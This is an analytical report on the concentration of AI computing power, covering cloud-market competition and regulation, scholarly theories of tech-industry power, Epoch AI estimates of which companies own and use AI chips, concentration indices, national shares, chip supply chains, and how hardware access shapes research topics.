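Regulators can act against such practices without changing what a data centre costs. In Britain, the CMA has since accepted voluntary commitments from the industry (Steptoe, *UK Competition and Markets Authority accepts voluntary commitments*). On 8 December 2026 the European Commission designated AWS and Microsoft Azure as "gatekeepers", the first cloud services to come under the EU's Digital Markets Act. The companies have six months to comply with rules on moving data and switching between services, and risk fines of up to 10 percent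 of their worldwide turnover (Kirkwood 2026, *AWS and Azure Face Scrutiny as EU Extends DMA Oversight to Cloud*). If customers then switch providers much more freely and the same few firms still lead, costs will look like the main cause of concentration. Rapid growth among smaller providers would mean that lock-in probably mattered more.

### How the cloud companies became owners

Tan and Thelen used industry reports, conference materials and company blog posts to trace how Amazon, Microsoft and Google reached this position. Amazon began renting out servers in 2006, after its engineers had split the software behind its online shop into separate services. Google, Microsoft, IBM, AT&T and Oracle followed, along with smaller firms such as Joyent and GoGrid. Their basic servers were much alike, so they competed on price. Between 2014 and 2016, when one provider cut its prices, a competitor usually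 did the same within days. AT&T, Dimension Data, Joyent and GoGrid dropped out, and the three companies with the most cash pulled ahead.

Tan and Thelen think the leaders accepted huge losses to drive out competitors, but the leaders may instead have had lower costs. Telling these explanations apart would require each provider's costs at the time, which companies do not publish in blog posts. The shake-out came about six years before ChatGPT, so the industry was already concentrated when the rush to build large AI models gave it a reason to spend far more.

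Tan and Thelen describe this spending as a move from owning few assets to owning many. Facebook grew very profitable without exceptional spending on equipment because storing user data is cheap, whereas running other companies' heavy computing is expensive. Cloud providers used to lease many of their data centres from property companies, but increasingly build and own them. Amazon, Microsoft and Google together invested more than $200 billion in data centres in 2024 and planned well over $300 billion of capital spending for 2025.

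The large cloud companies work with several partners for each part of the system rather than trying to own everything, because the best chip or software of one year may be out of date the next. Sometimes they invest in a partner to keep it from working closely with a competing cloud. Microsoft's investment in OpenAI is the best-known example. The balance of power varies by partner. Microsoft needs Nvidia's chips at least as much as Nvidia needs Microsoft's business, while smaller software companies have much less leverage.

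Those smaller companies provide the article's most direct evidence on priorities. Microsoft presents new hardware and AI features at its annual conference, Ignite, and software companies that sell through its cloud look to the conference when deciding what to develop next, so Microsoft does not have to order them to add AI to their products. However, Tan and Thelen do not examine what any particular company would have made otherwise.

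In Tan and Thelen's account, the shift to heavy assets also ties companies and the government more closely together. Earlier internet companies could move operations to a country with lower taxes or looser rules, but a data centre stays where it is built. Its owner needs local permits and electricity, and so has a strong reason to stay on good terms with the government. The government rents computing for its agencies and armed forces, and wants to stay ahead of China. Tan and Thelen call this a "techno-nationalist alliance", in which the US government speeds up construction at home and restricts chip exports to competitors.

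Many technology executives who had opposed Donald Trump during his first term courted him around the start of his second. Owning data centres that cannot be moved gave them a plausible motive, but it is probably only part of the explanation. Their companies already owned large data centres in the first term, although they had much less invested in them. Tan and Thelen acknowledge other motives, including fear of reprisal. One of their examples, Sam Altman, ran OpenAI, which rented most of its compute, so immovable property explains his change of tone only indirectly.

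The word "alliance" may also overstate how freely companies cooperate with governments. Jack Taggart and Seth Schindler argue in *Oligarchic sovereignty* (forum by Atal, Taggart and colleagues, 2025) that governments often conscript technology companies into national projects. Apple tried to keep access to both the American and Chinese markets and moved some production to India and Vietnam, but the Trump administration reprimanded it for not moving the work to the United States. Apple faced this pressure even though contractors do most of its manufacturing, and companies that own data centres probably find it harder to resist.

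### Founders and networks

Tan and Thelen's explanation depends little on who runs the companies, but Julie Cohen, a law professor at Georgetown University, thinks who runs them matters a great deal. In *Oligarchy, State, and Cryptopia* (2025), she defines oligarchy as extreme concentrations of wealth that people use to obtain and protect lasting personal advantage. She argues that a small group of technology oligarchs combines personal control of companies with control of infrastructure that other people cannot avoid using.

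A founder's personal control often comes from dual-class shares, which give the founder more votes per share than other investors. If a founder owns 10 percent of a company in shares with ten votes each, and all other shares have one vote, the founder casts 100 of every 190 votes, or about 53 percent. Other shareholders cannot remove this founder, and a fine on the company rarely costs its leader anything personally. Companies that raise money from the public normally accept more accountability in return, but Cohen argues that these founders got the money without accepting that accountability.

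Cohen's account fits Google and Meta, which have dual-class shares, better than Amazon and Microsoft, which do not. The founders of Amazon and Microsoft held majorities when the companies first sold shares but no longer do. These two companies run the two largest clouds in Europe, so founder control cannot explain concentrated compute in general, though it may explain how some owners use it. If she is right, Google and Meta should pursue their founders' projects through years of losses more often than comparable companies with ordinary shares.

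In *Reckoning with the Political Economy of AI*, Vertesi, boyd and colleagues (2026) give individuals a smaller role. They argue that boards, investors and finance chiefs constrain even famous chief executives, and that founders with extra votes still depend on financial markets. They locate power in the ties among companies, investors and officials. They call it "network-making power", the sociologist Manuel Castells's term for the ability to arrange networks of people, money and technology so that others work towards one's own goals. For example, a company that invests in a developer, rents it chips and sells its models to other businesses can influence that developer in several ways, and the company's share of any one of these markets would not reveal them all.

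A change of leadership could help test the two accounts. If a founder with a majority of the votes left and the company soon gave its compute to different projects, that would support Cohen. If its priorities stayed the same because its investors, suppliers and customers had not changed, Vertesi and colleagues would have the better explanation.

### Does technical debate distract from ownership?

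Vertesi and colleagues also make a claim about critics of AI. They list five "decoys", subjects that draw attention away from who is gaining wealth and power:

- what AI really is
- whether its advance is inevitable
- how it will disrupt jobs
- whether it is safe
- how governments should regulate it as a technology

People can contribute to the distraction without intending to. A researcher who measures bias in a chatbot may want to hold its developer to account, but on this view the work also helps make the technology seem settled and governable. In *Tech Elites Don't Just Evade the State, They Change It*, a review of Cohen's article, Cofone (2026) similarly warns that debates limited to "AI safety" miss the centre of power.

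Technical debate can crowd out attention to ownership only if the people discussing chatbots might otherwise have studied who owns the chips. Vertesi and colleagues argue from theory and examples and do not measure whether this is so. The CMA carried out its two-year inquiry while arguments about chatbots were at their height, and the European Commission opened its cloud investigations soon afterwards. This counts against a general distraction, but AI ethics researchers, for whom the paper was written, may still have been distracted. Vertesi and colleagues note that many academics and charities recast their work around AI in 2023 to win funding. Comparing these groups' projects before and after that year would show whether any of them dropped work on ownership.

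Technical details can also lead an investigator to questions of ownership. The CMA learned how providers keep customers by studying, among other things, data transfers, incompatible interfaces and delays between clouds. It would be hard to explain why customers stay without discussing these details.

The broader claim is difficult to refute as written. By its logic, companies that oppose regulation are protecting their power, and companies that request regulation, as Altman did before the US Senate in 2023, are using it to secure their position. If a regulator acts against one company, the network can "shape-shift" and regroup elsewhere. Critics who argue about AI add to its momentum, and the industry can absorb outside challengers. Each of these can happen, but if every outcome counts as confirmation, the claim is open to Debnam's objection to nondecisions.

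Vertesi and colleagues leave some room to test their claim. They say that the future is open and that DeepSeek, a Chinese developer of cheap AI models, or freely available models might disrupt the network. They also prefer the Digital Markets Act to the EU's AI Act because it regulates relations between companies. If they are right, gatekeeper rules like those in the Digital Markets Act should reduce customers' dependence on the largest clouds, and product rules like those in the AI Act should not. Researchers could check this after AWS and Azure have to comply in June 2027, using a measure chosen in advance, such as the share of customers who switch. Otherwise, anyone could attribute a disappointing result to shape-shifting. If switching increased after product rules but not after gatekeeper rules, that would be evidence against the claim.

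One of their examples, that many American AI companies tried to shut DeepSeek out, already looks weaker than they suggest, because programmers still use Chinese models. In July 2026, Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, accounted for about 66 percent of activity on OpenRouter, a service that gives programmers access to many developers' models, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). That figure leaves out everyone who goes to a developer directly. These models also need chips to run, so Marciniak's point that a variety of products can depend on concentrated infrastructure may well apply to them.

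### Competition among suppliers

Microsoft and AWS deny that the cloud market is closed. Data Centre Review's *AWS, Microsoft to face competition probe as CMA concludes UK cloud market* (2025) reports that Microsoft told the CMA the market had "never been so dynamic and competitive", and that AWS said there was clear evidence of robust competition. Both have an obvious interest in saying so, but some of the CMA's own findings support them. AWS's share of basic cloud infrastructure fell after 2020, while Microsoft's and Google's grew. The CMA also concluded that rivals could profitably compete against the discounts many providers offer to customers who promise to spend a certain amount. Oracle, a latecomer, became the main cloud partner in Stargate, a plan for $500 billion of AI data centres.

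This rivalry weakens each company's hold on its customers, since a large customer that dislikes Amazon's terms can bargain with Microsoft, Google or Oracle. The rivalry does much less to weaken the hyperscalers as a group, because business that Amazon loses to Microsoft stays with a hyperscaler. The high returns at Microsoft and AWS also suggest that competition has been less intense than their replies imply. The companies also cooperate. Google, Microsoft and Meta joined several chip makers to create a standard for connecting AI chips and left out Nvidia, whose technology dominates. If the standard succeeds, it will weaken Nvidia's position and probably strengthen theirs.

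Developers that spread their work over several suppliers gain similar protection. Anthropic can shift jobs if Amazon runs short of capacity or makes unwelcome demands. But few developers may be able to do this. Tan and Thelen cite a survey in which 81 percent of firms used more than one cloud provider, but the survey dates from 2019, and having accounts with two providers is much easier than moving work between them. The CMA found that few small and medium-sized customers used several clouds, and that large ones still spent most of their money with one provider. Even a developer that can move its work freely depends on the hyperscalers if they are its only suppliers. Anthropic's contract with SpaceXAI reduces its dependence on them, because SpaceXAI is not part of that group.

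Specialist cloud firms such as CoreWeave, which mainly rent out AI chips, are a more serious challenge to the group than Joyent or GoGrid were. The few developers that rent most AI chips do not need hundreds of other services or a sales organisation like AWS's, where about 60,000 people worked on customer relations in 2023. A developer that keeps a cluster busy day and night also gains little from pooling, and its long contract can help a specialist borrow money for chips.

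Specialists still have to buy those chips, usually from Nvidia, and have no older businesses whose profits could cover years of losses. Hyperscalers may also rent some of the specialists' capacity, which brings it back under the group's control. Specialists therefore weaken the group's hold most when they rent directly to developers and can get chips without a hyperscaler's help. In 2025 the CMA judged other cloud providers significantly weaker than Microsoft, AWS and Google in AI computing and related services.

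More efficient methods could reduce the need for large fleets, unless people respond by using AI much more. When DeepSeek released a capable model in early 2025 that had cost far less to train than its American rivals, share prices fell because investors wondered whether anyone needed so many data centres. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, replied that cheaper AI would increase demand. The economist William Stanley Jevons had observed the same effect in the nineteenth century, when more efficient engines led Britain to burn more coal. If a new method cuts the compute per task to a fifth, total compute use still grows if people run more than five times as many tasks.

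Growth in total use would reassure the owners of data centres, but it does not determine who controls AI computing. More organisations can carry out a task that needs a fifth as many chips, and some of them could own the chips themselves. The largest companies, however, can apply the same efficiency gains to many more chips and stay ahead. Efficiency therefore weakens their control over existing AI capabilities more than their control over the most capable new models. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) similarly concludes that small models, open-weight releases and rented capacity make the market easier to enter but leave developers dependent on advanced chips and large clouds.

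The effect of cheaper chips depends on who can buy them. Chips on open sale would help specialists, universities and any company that wanted its own cluster. When Google or Amazon designs a cheaper chip mainly for its own data centres, it takes business from Nvidia and gains a cost advantage over smaller clouds. A developer that switches to these chips relies less on Nvidia but more on Google or Amazon.

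## Estimates of who owns and who uses AI computing

Companies that buy AI chips rarely publish how many they have, so researchers have to estimate how much compute the hyperscalers own from the revenue that chip sellers report to investors. Epoch AI does this in a public dataset on chip owners, and it keeps a separate dataset on the developers that use the chips. Ownership is considerably more concentrated than use, though how much more depends on difficult choices about what to count.

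### From chip sales to owners

The first step is to estimate how many chips each designer has sold. Most designers do not disclose this, so Epoch AI infers sales of Nvidia and AMD chips from the companies' revenue. The second step, dividing the chips among buyers, is easy for Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips, because until the end of 2025 each company kept its own chips and rented out time on them. It is much harder for Nvidia, which has many customers and whose chips provide most of the world's AI compute.

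Microsoft's share shows how the method works. Financial analysts estimated that Microsoft accounted for about 19 percent of Nvidia's total revenue in 2024. Data-centre products brought in about 88 percent of that revenue, and Microsoft presumably bought little else from Nvidia, so its share of data-centre revenue was a little over 21 percent. Epoch AI applies this percentage to Nvidia's sales of AI chips outside China and then corrects for price, since hyperscalers pay less than other buyers. If they make up a share h of the market and get a discount d, each dollar they spend buys more chips than the average dollar, by a factor of:

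(1 − h × d) ÷ (1 − d)

Hyperscalers buy about half of Nvidia's data-centre products, and the research firm SemiAnalysis estimates their discount at 5 to 10 percent. Correcting for this discount therefore adds 3 to 6 percent to their chip counts.

Most of the analysts' figures stop in early 2025, so estimates for later periods rely on other evidence. Nvidia repeatedly told investors that its largest cloud customers accounted for about half of its data-centre revenue, which limits the total of their individual shares. Epoch AI's researchers also checked the shares against capital spending. If Meta's share of Nvidia's sales had stayed at 11 percent, Nvidia equipment would have made up a shrinking part of Meta's capital spending in 2025, even though Meta was rushing to build AI data centres. That seemed wrong, so they raised their estimate of Meta's share to about 13 percent.

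None of these inputs is certain, so the last step is a Monte Carlo simulation. A computer picks a plausible value for every input at random, calculates the result and repeats this thousands of times. The middle result becomes the published estimate, and the 5th and 95th percentiles bound a 90 percent range. This range accounts only for the uncertainties that the researchers included in the simulation.

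CoreWeave, the largest specialist cloud firm, offers a rare chance to test the method because it publishes its power capacity and some of its chip counts. Epoch AI's researchers estimated a fleet that would have earned about $4.9 billion in 2025 at typical rental prices, and CoreWeave actually earned $5.1 billion. This is encouraging, but the hyperscalers disclose far less than CoreWeave, so the estimates for them may be less accurate.

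Past revisions show how wrong these estimates can be. In January 2026, Epoch AI raised its estimate of the total computing capacity of Google's TPUs by 36 percent, after experts said Google had moved to newer models faster than Epoch had assumed. Two months later, it cut its estimate of the number of Amazon's Trainium2 chips from about 2.5 million to 1.4 million, after Amazon disclosed actual volumes. Epoch had extrapolated the earlier figure from Project Rainier.

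Errors of this kind affect the estimated shares of individual companies more than the combined share of the five hyperscalers. If the current TPU figure were too high by the same 36 percent, Google's share of the world's AI compute would drop from about 25 to 21 percent, but the combined share would drop by less than two points. A mistake about who buys Nvidia's chips would change the combined share more. The five own around 60 percent of Nvidia's AI compute by these estimates. If they actually owned 55 percent, their share of all AI compute would be about three points lower.

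These estimates also define ownership loosely. Epoch AI assigns chips to companies informally and warns against using the figures for financial analysis. It counts all of the Colossus 2 data centre in Memphis as SpaceXAI's, although outside investors own part of it. At the Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, Oracle reportedly buys the chips, OpenAI uses them, and Crusoe and Blue Owl own or partly own the site.

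### What the five hyperscalers own

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in the first quarter of 2024, according to Epoch AI. An Epoch AI newsletter gave rounder figures for the same dataset, about two-thirds and 60 percent.

Google owned the most AI computing capacity, about 5 million H100 equivalents (H100e), with a 90 percent range of 4.3 to 5.9 million. Three-quarters of that came from TPUs, Google's own chips, and Google would not have led without them, according to Epoch AI's breakdown by manufacturer. Meta owned about 10 percent of the world total. These estimates exclude the chips that Meta and Microsoft design for themselves, which both companies have made in much smaller numbers than Google and Amazon have made theirs.

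Owners outside the group also expanded quickly. The world's stock of AI compute roughly tripled in 2025 and their share of it fell only slightly, so their holdings must have more than doubled. CoreWeave had about 850,000 H100e at the end of the year, about 4 percent of the total, and has cited an estimate that it is larger than the next fifteen specialist clouds in the United States and Europe combined. SpaceXAI had about 550,000. The rest belonged to dozens of smaller clouds, to Chinese companies, and to firms such as Tesla that bought chips for their own products. Some of the smaller clouds have government backing. Nvidia says that 15 percent of its data-centre revenue in 2025 came from "sovereign AI", its name for projects meant to give a country its own computing capacity.

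At the end of November 2026, the ownership data still ran only through the fourth quarter of 2025. There are signs that the hyperscalers' share has stopped rising. Nvidia reported that in the quarter ending in January 2026, its sales to other customers grew faster than its sales to hyperscalers, which still accounted for slightly more than half of its data-centre revenue. Anthropic, which had rented nearly all its compute, ordered $21 billion worth of TPUs to own. If Broadcom, Google's partner in making TPUs, delivers its planned gigawatt in 2026, Anthropic will receive roughly 600,000 chips, or about 1.4 million H100e, which is more than all the compute it was using in December 2025.

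*The Changing Shape of the U.S. AI Capex Boom* (Klein, 2026) describes the AI laboratories as becoming hyperscalers themselves. That may be premature, because Anthropic's order would be between a tenth and a fifth of the TPUs made in 2026, and Google would presumably keep most of the others. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) also reports that Broadcom doubled its shipments of TPU capacity in a single quarter, so Google's fleet is probably growing very fast too.

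### What the leading developers use

OpenAI owned almost none of this compute but probably used more than any other developer. The table gives Epoch AI's estimates for December 2025 and the main evidence for each.

| Developer | Median (H100e) | 90 percent range (H100e) | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | Power capacity that OpenAI disclosed |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | Google's fleet and a rough guess at DeepMind's part of it |
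| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | OpenAI's estimate of Anthropic's power capacity |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | Meta's fleet and a rough guess at the laboratory's part of it |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | Capacity of its data centres in Memphis |

The quality of the evidence varies a lot. OpenAI disclosed that it had 1.9 gigawatts of capacity, which Epoch AI converted into a number of chips using the mix of chip models Nvidia was selling at the time. A separate calculation based on OpenAI's reported spending on cloud computing gave 1.64 million H100e, close to the 1.74 million in the table. For the end of 2024, the same two methods gave 384,000 and 506,000, a difference of about a third, so the close match for 2025 may be partly luck.

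The estimate of Anthropic's computing capacity depends on a memo from OpenAI to its investors, which put that capacity at 1.4 gigawatts. OpenAI had an interest in making a competitor look small, but the figure seems high, if anything. It is nearly three-quarters of OpenAI's power capacity, while Anthropic's reported spending on cloud computing in 2025 was only 42 percent of OpenAI's. Anthropic may have added most of its capacity late in the year or paid less for each chip, which could explain the difference. The size of Project Rainier also makes a total below about half a million H100 equivalents very unlikely.

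The estimates for Google DeepMind and Meta's laboratory are uncertain mostly because it is unclear how their parent companies divide their computing fleets. Google owned about three times as much compute as DeepMind used. The rest was used by cloud customers, used for other Google products, or not yet running. So although Google had the most chips, DeepMind may not have had the most compute of any laboratory. Its estimated range overlaps OpenAI's almost completely.

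The user of a data centre can also change much faster than its owner. In spring 2026 SpaceXAI agreed to rent all of its Colossus 1 data centre, about 300,000 H100e, to Anthropic. Epoch AI's list of record-breaking data centres now shows SpaceXAI as the owner and Anthropic as the user. An ownership table would not show that one developer had handed a large part of its capacity to a competitor.

The order in the table may already be out of date. Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* reports that Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing and related infrastructure between July and September 2026, and that OpenAI's spending is growing more slowly, tripling each year. The dataset also covers only American developers so far. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) says this is because the researchers know the American industry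 better, although they believe that these five developers had the most compute.

Hyperscalers rent computing capacity from other companies as well as renting out their own. Meta rents from Google and CoreWeave, and Microsoft rents chips from specialist clouds and then rents them to its own customers. The hyperscalers' 71 percent share therefore understates the capacity they hold when rented chips are included.

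### The size of the world total

The medians for the five developers add up to about 6.1 million H100e. Whether that is a minority of the world's AI compute depends on the total, for which Epoch AI gives three possible figures:

- **20 million H100e** is everything that chip companies had sold by the end of 2025. It includes chips that were still in a server factory, in a warehouse or waiting for electricity. The five developers' share would be 31 percent.
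- **16 million** is everything sold by the end of September 2025. It is an estimate of the chips actually running in December, on the assumption that a chip takes three months to go from sale to use. The share would be 38 percent.
- **12 million** assumes that it takes six months. The share would be 51 percent.

Dividing the developers' 6.1 million by the 20 million figure understates their share, because it compares running chips with all the chips ever sold. The estimates for Google DeepMind and Meta's laboratory exclude chips that their parent companies had bought but not yet switched on, and OpenAI's figure comes from the power capacity it was using.

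The 51 percent figure has a less obvious flaw, in the other direction. If chips took six months to install, Google and Meta would also have had fewer running, so the 6.1 million would be too high. With the researchers' installation factors for a six-month delay, the estimate falls to about 1.3 million for DeepMind and about 0.8 million for Meta's laboratory. The five would then have about 5.6 million in total, or 47 percent of 12 million.

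A share of 38 to 47 percent is therefore more defensible than either extreme. The true figure could still lie outside that range, because the five estimates could all be wrong in the same direction. The developers would have 4.3 million H100e between them if each were at the bottom of its range, and 8.8 million if each were at the top. Some of the errors would probably cancel out. CoreWeave said that installation took about three months in early 2025 and only weeks by the end of the year, which suggests a short delay between the sale of chips and their use. But Nvidia often books a sale when it ships to a server manufacturer, before the cloud company receives anything.

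All three totals are now far too small to use with current figures. Liang (2026) reported in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* that in July 2026 the large data centres on Epoch AI's list had the capacity of about 12 million H100s, or 27 percent of the AI compute in use worldwide. That would put the world total at about 44 million, but this estimate is rough because the list includes sites still under construction.

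### A concentration index

A combined share such as 71 percent hides how the five companies compare with one another. The Herfindahl–Hirschman index (HHI), which competition authorities use, takes this into account by adding up the squares of all the shares in a market:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

Each s is one company's share in percent. A monopoly scores 100², or 10,000, and a market split equally among 100 companies scores 100. Because the shares are squared, a company with 20 percent of the market adds as much to the index as four companies with 10 percent each.

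Google has about 25 percent of the world's AI compute and Meta about 10. That leaves 36 percent for Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle, or 12 each if they are equal. If the remaining 29 percent is spread over many small owners, the index is:

25² + 10² + (3 × 12²) = 625 + 100 + 432 = 1,157

Changing the assumptions has little effect on the result. Microsoft is much larger than Oracle, and a split of 18, 12 and 6 percent would raise the index to 1,229. CoreWeave's 4 percent would add fewer than 20 points.

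Under the merger guidelines that the US Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission published in 2023, a market is highly concentrated when the index is above 1,800. Ownership of AI compute falls near the bottom of the range from 1,000 to 1,800, which the Justice Department calls moderately concentrated. A merger between two owners with 12 percent each would add 288 points and still leave the index well below 1,800. If Google bought one of them, the index would reach 1,757, but the agencies would still presume harm under the guidelines because the new company would have more than 30 percent of the market.

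The index is not a reliable guide here, although it suggests that the worry about concentrated compute is rather exaggerated. Competition authorities calculate it for a market, meaning a set of products among which customers can choose, and the world's AI chips are not one market. Nobody could rent Meta's chips in 2025, and only about half of Google's machine-learning compute served its cloud business. Leaving out Meta's chips and the other half of Google's lowers the index to about 980, assuming the remaining owners rent out all of theirs.

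Narrowing the market to frontier developers, by contrast, makes it look more concentrated. The index is about 325 when the five developers' use is counted as shares of the 16-million total, assuming that many small users account for everything else. It rises to about 2,200, which is highly concentrated, when only the compute used by these five is counted. Part of the increase is arithmetic, because the index for five companies cannot be lower than 2,000. Which market to use depends on the concern. A hospital that wants to run a small model can turn to the whole market, while the 2,200 figure is more relevant to concerns about who can train the most capable models.

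The index also leaves out the relationship between chip owners and the developers who rent from them. If five companies owned 71 percent of the chips and only rented them out, they would want every developer's business, and a developer facing a price increase could switch to another owner. If each of those companies also developed AI models, the index would still be 1,157, but some of them would gain if their customers fell behind, and in a shortage they could supply their own laboratories first. The actual market is closer to this second case. Google rents chips to Anthropic and competes with it through Gemini. Amazon also rents chips to Anthropic and competes with it, and is a shareholder in the company.

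Low concentration protects tenants only if another owner has chips to spare. Demand for AI chips still exceeds supply, as Epoch AI's *Topic Overview* (2026) points out, and long contracts tie up much of the existing capacity. But those contracts also limit what an owner can do. Amazon's chips in Indiana count entirely towards Amazon's share, although Anthropic has a claim on their use for years. The index can therefore overstate or understate an owner's power, and finding out which requires knowing the terms of the contracts.

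The ownership shares are measured in H100e, which reflects training capacity better than inference capacity because inference depends more on memory. Li found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew almost twice as much in a year as its capacity in 8-bit operations. Owners with the newest chips probably have a larger share of useful inference capacity than of H100e, and those with older chips a smaller one.

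### Countries

AI compute appears far more concentrated when measured by country. Bogaart and colleagues estimate that about 72 percent of the world's new AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China. The US share was 78 percent in the first half of 2026, according to *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026). These estimates come mainly from customs records. Manufacturers package nearly all advanced AI chips in Taiwan, so its exports show much of where the chips go.

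China has about 18 percent of the world's AI chips but only about a tenth of the computing capacity, because the average chip in China has little more than half the capacity of the average chip worldwide. This difference has been attributed to China's dependence on less powerful chips and to export controls.

Smuggling makes China's share harder to estimate. Customs records may well assign a smuggled chip to the country where a middleman first received it. Epoch AI's researchers estimate that between 300,000 and 1.6 million H100e of Nvidia chips reached mainland China illegally in 2024 and 2025, which would be 1.5 to 8 percent of all the AI compute sold worldwide by the end of 2025. They put China's legal purchases of Nvidia compute since 2022 at about 400,000 H100e.

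The 72 percent for the United States and the 71 percent for the hyperscalers measure different things, and their closeness is a coincidence. The first covers all chips located in the country, whoever owns them, while the second covers chips owned by five American companies, including chips located in Europe or Asia.

*AI Compute Sovereignty* (2025), by Zoe Hawkins, Vili Lehdonvirta and Boxi Wu of the University of Oxford, examines countries' control over the computing they depend on. It distinguishes between where a data centre is, which country its operator comes from and which country's companies supply the chips. It identifies 33 countries with AI data centres, about one in six of the world's states. A Microsoft data centre full of Nvidia chips in the Netherlands is subject to Dutch planning and data protection law, but its operator and chip supplier are both American. A count of countries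 also gives a country with a few thousand chips the same weight as the United States, so it is better for showing which countries have no AI data centres than for comparing the countries that have them.

The largest sites are distributed even more unevenly. Only three of the sixty largest AI data centres are in China, according to Liang. Such lists rely on public records and satellite images, which may miss Chinese sites more often than American ones, and they cover only a minority of the world's compute.

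How worrying the American share is depends partly on how one groups countries. Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) argue in *The Compute Coalition*, a Carnegie Endowment paper, that AI infrastructure will shape the global balance of power and that democracies have only a short time to pull ahead. On that view, it makes sense to combine American, European and Japanese compute, but a European government that fears losing access to American cloud services has reason to count its own compute separately.

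### Chip design, fabrication and memory

AI chips have fewer suppliers than owners. By the end of 2025, Nvidia had sold chips equivalent to more than 13 million H100s, about 65 percent of the 20 million sold worldwide. Google's TPUs made up about 19 percent. These two shares alone give a Herfindahl-Hirschman index of nearly 4,600 for chip design, four times the figure for ownership and far above the US threshold for a highly concentrated market.

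Manufacturing is even more concentrated. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes the processors that Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon design. TSMC depends on the Dutch company ASML, the only maker of the machines that print the finest patterns on chips. AI chips also need stacks of very fast memory, and three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make nearly all of it. A market divided among three companies has a Herfindahl-Hirschman index of at least 3,333. In November 2026 Klein described both processors and memory as scarce and said suppliers were investing more in response.

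The variety of chips on offer therefore gives less protection than it seems to. A developer that moves from Nvidia's chips to Google's TPUs changes its chip designer and perhaps its cloud provider, but TSMC still makes its processors and one of the same three companies makes its memory. An earthquake in Taiwan or a blockade of the island would affect every large owner at once.

Suppliers have a different kind of power from owners. TSMC and the memory makers do not see what anyone runs on the chips, and they have little say in it after a sale. They have more influence before the sale, when orders exceed production and they have to decide whose to fill. Nvidia seems to use this position partly against the hyperscalers. According to Epoch AI, it supports specialist clouds, and has invested in some of them, to keep a few powerful buyers from dominating the market. Nvidia's dominance of chip design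 is thus one reason ownership of AI computing is not more concentrated. Its support also makes some of the hyperscalers' main competitors dependent on Nvidia, which sells them their chips and owns part of some of them.

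## Evidence from research papers on whether computing access steers topics

Some kinds of research cost less to run on AI chips than others, so the chips can influence what researchers study even if the chips' owners do not intend it. Hooker (2020) coined the term "hardware lottery" for cases where an idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software rather than because it is better than the alternatives.

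### The hardware lottery

Hooker's main example is the neural network, the type of program behind almost all of today's AI. Researchers had worked out most of the essential ideas by the late 1980s. But training a network takes enormous numbers of multiplications that can run at the same time, and the processors of that period did their calculations mostly one after another. Neural networks looked like a dead end for about two decades, until researchers began to run them on graphics processors designed for video games. In 2012 a Google team used 16,000 ordinary processor cores to train a network that could recognise cats. A year later another team did the same with two ordinary cores and four graphics processors.

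Research ideas can also be neglected because they run poorly on common hardware. Capsule networks, a 2017 design for keeping track of how the parts of an image fit together, rely on operations that are slow on common AI chips. Researchers testing them must wait longer for each result or write special code, so fewer people try, and chip designers see little demand for hardware that suits them. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) raises the possibility that the same could happen to text diffusion, in which a model refines a whole passage over several rounds instead of writing it word by word. Most language models use another design, the Transformer, and chip makers increasingly build for it.

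Researchers also have some influence on which chips get built. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) advises them to develop methods for new kinds of hardware before they are widely available, which would give manufacturers a reason to build them. This is easiest at a company such as Google, which employs both AI researchers and chip designers. A university group that develops methods for a chip that doesn't exist yet may wait years for it.

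Hooker acknowledges that it is hard to know what would have happened with different hardware. Neural networks also lacked large datasets in the 1980s, so better chips might have brought their success forward by much less than two decades. The effect she describes comes from researchers using the same kind of chip, and it does not require concentrated ownership. Graphics processors were consumer goods that a doctoral student could buy in a shop, and they still drew a whole field towards one family of methods.

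Most of the evidence on today's researchers comes from their papers. Papers can show who publishes, which work others cite, and which topics researchers choose, but people often confuse the three. Only a change in topics would show that computing steers research, and such changes are the hardest of the three to measure.

### Who publishes

Universities used to train most of the largest AI models. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues, 2024) examined 650 notable models and picked out the quarter that used the most computing for their time. Academic laboratories produced about 65 percent of these in the early 2010s but about 10 percent in the early 2020s. In 2022, teams made up entirely of company researchers produced 81 percent. Of the 23 models released that year with more than a billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), universities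 produced one on their own.

Besiroglu and colleagues also studied about 1.2 million papers in 25 branches of machine learning from 2012 to 2021. A 10 percent rise in computing-related words in a branch's abstracts was associated with a 1.73 percent fall in the share of papers by purely academic teams. At that rate, if such words became twice as common in a branch where 70 percent of papers were academic-only, that share would fall to about 62 percent.

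Their list of words is broad, including "GPU" and "parallelism" but also "size", "days", "months" and "engineering". They report that other reasonable lists gave similar results. A more serious problem is that a paper with even one company researcher no longer counts as academic-only. Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos (2022), in *A narrowing of AI research?*, found that 60 percent of AI papers with a company author also had one from an educational institution. Part of the decline may therefore reflect professors who stayed in their field but began working with companies that had more chips.

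Universities still publish many papers about large models. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) covers 34,828 papers that eight leading conferences accepted between 2022 and 2024. Of these, 5,889 were about foundation models, which are large general-purpose models that people adapt to many tasks. With some rejected papers included, academic institutions accounted for 4,851 papers and companies for 1,425. Most of this work needs little equipment. The median accepted paper used four GPUs, though a few projects that used very many raised the mean to 46. Only 13 percent of the papers were about pre-training, the first and most expensive stage of producing a model.

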